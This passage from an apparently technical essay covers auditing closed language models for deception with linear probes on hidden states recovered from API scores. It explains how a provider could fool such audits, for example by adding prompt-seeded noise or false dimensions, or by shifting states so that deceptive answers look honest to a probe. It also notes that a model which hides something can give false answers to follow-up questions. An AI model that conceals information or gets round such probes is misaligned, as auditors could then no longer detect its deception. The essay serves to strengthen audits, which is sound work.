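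In the stricter control, the auditor assigns random labels to something that recurs in the data. With statements about cities, for example, the auditor could flip a coin for each city and give every statement about it the same label. A probe that predicts these labels well on new statements about the same cities has learned to recognise the cities. If it is as accurate as the truth probe, the truth probe may have learned which cities tend to appear in true statements. Testing the truth probe on cities missing from its training data would show whether it has.

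An outsider can't run Bao and colleagues' control of replacing a model's weights with random numbers. The nearest substitute is to train the same probe on simple word counts, or on an open model's hidden states for the same text. The auditor can't attribute to the closed model any accuracy that these probes also reach.

If an interface provides scores only with reasoning off, the auditor is studying the model in a mode that customers may rarely use. A model that answers immediately might make a mistake that it would have corrected after reasoning. It might also lack any plan to deceive, because it did no reasoning in which to form one. Auditors therefore need separate evidence before applying results from a probe trained in this mode to the model with reasoning on.

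### When the provider changes the scores

Everything so far assumes that the displayed scores are the model's unaltered scores. A provider may change them to protect its technology or to pass an audit.

Fresh random noise is the easiest alteration for an auditor to deal with, because averaging repeated requests reduces it. Cutting the noise to a tenth of its original size takes 100 requests per prompt. A provider could prevent this by calculating the noise from the prompt, so that every repeated request returns the same noise.

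False dimensions, like the 256 random ones that Carlini and colleagues added to GPT-2 Small, are a subtler problem. These were weak enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged, but whitening would stretch them until they varied as much as the real dimensions. A quarter of the whitened state's variance would then be noise. An auditor could spot the false dimensions by sending the same prompt several times, since their values would change while those of the real ones stayed nearly constant. Here too, the provider could hide them by calculating the random numbers from the prompt.

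A dishonest provider could go further and insert a misleading signal. The recovered state depends equally on likely and unlikely tokens, but customers notice only the likely ones. If the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, a provider could move it in at least 3,096 independent directions without changing the logits of the 1,000 most likely tokens. It could use one of those directions to make deceptive answers look honest to a probe. The altered logits would stay inside the usual subspace, so the least-squares residual wouldn't expose the change.

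There is no firm evidence that a provider does this. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claimed that OpenAI calculates its displayed log-probabilities separately from the probabilities it samples from, to hide certain special tokens. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this there, and hiding a few tokens wouldn't harm most audits. Zhang and colleagues' search could serve as a partial check, because logits with continuous noise added afterwards would usually stop matching the values that BF16 can represent, unless the provider rounded them again.

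### Better ways to get the same answer

Behavioural testing, which judges a model by its replies, works on every model in the table. It measures what the model does, which is usually what people care about most. Follow-up questions can cover what the first reply leaves out. OpenAI's Decisions API, which became generally available in October 2026, makes this easier by letting GPT-6 Luna answer up to 400 questions in one request. But a bare "yes" gives an auditor less information than the probability of "yes", and a model whose first reply conceals something can also give false answers to the follow-up questions.

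Probing an open model is the best way to develop a method because researchers can use every layer, change the activations and check each label. The results transfer poorly to a closed model, though, because the open model's hidden states contain none of the information that the closed model encoded but did not include in its replies.

The provider could also run the probes. An auditor would send labelled training prompts and unlabelled test prompts, and the provider would return a probe's score for each test prompt at every layer. This would remove most of the problems with noise, missing scores and the last layer, but the auditor would have to trust the provider's numbers. OpenAI already monitors GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment and may stop a conversation for review, but this internal monitoring gives an outside auditor nothing to check.

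As a compromise, a provider could multiply the hidden states from any layer by a secret rotation and give the results to the auditor. Linear probes would work exactly as well, with or without an L2 penalty, as long as the provider used the same rotation for every prompt at that layer. The provider wouldn't have to release its weights or reveal the model's true coordinates. Sharing these states would still reveal the model's width, and the final hidden states combined with displayed scores would gradually reveal the output layer up to a rotation.

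The auditor could use an ordinary API to check the final-layer states that the provider supplies. The difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" is a fixed weighted sum of the state's entries. If each state has 4,096 entries and the auditor has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, the auditor could fit the weights on most of the questions and predict the difference on the rest. Invented states would fail this check unless they predicted the real differences. The check wouldn't cover the middle layers, where the provider could still supply false data.

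Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors limited to inputs and outputs may miss rare failures, have trouble explaining the failures they find, and can be misled by the model's explanations. With access to weights, activations and gradients (which show how small internal changes affect the output), auditors can search for failures more efficiently. They can also fine-tune the model to check for dangerous abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and internal test results.

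Giving auditors the weights creates a security risk, because anyone who can copy them could leak them. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could instead work on the company's premises, or use an interface that runs internal tests without releasing the weights. The rotated states would fit this second arrangement.

Kumar's probes generalised badly, and Sam and colleagues' follow-up questions often did as well as probes. These results give some reason to doubt that internal access is worth much yet, and they show that a probe's score shouldn't settle an audit by itself. They don't favour black-box access, since an auditor with internal access can ask the same follow-up questions and also examine the model's internals. Researchers also needed internal access to discover the probes' weakness.

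Recovered states would give an auditor only a small part of what Casper and colleagues ask for. The auditor could use them to probe one layer, but not to compute gradients, fine-tune the model or change earlier activations. For a closed model, an agreement with the provider is therefore likely to achieve more than a cleverer way of querying its API. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. These commitments would help with probing only if the evaluators may save activations from the deployed model on prompts they choose. Evaluators who can only run more prompts or read internal reports still could not train a probe.
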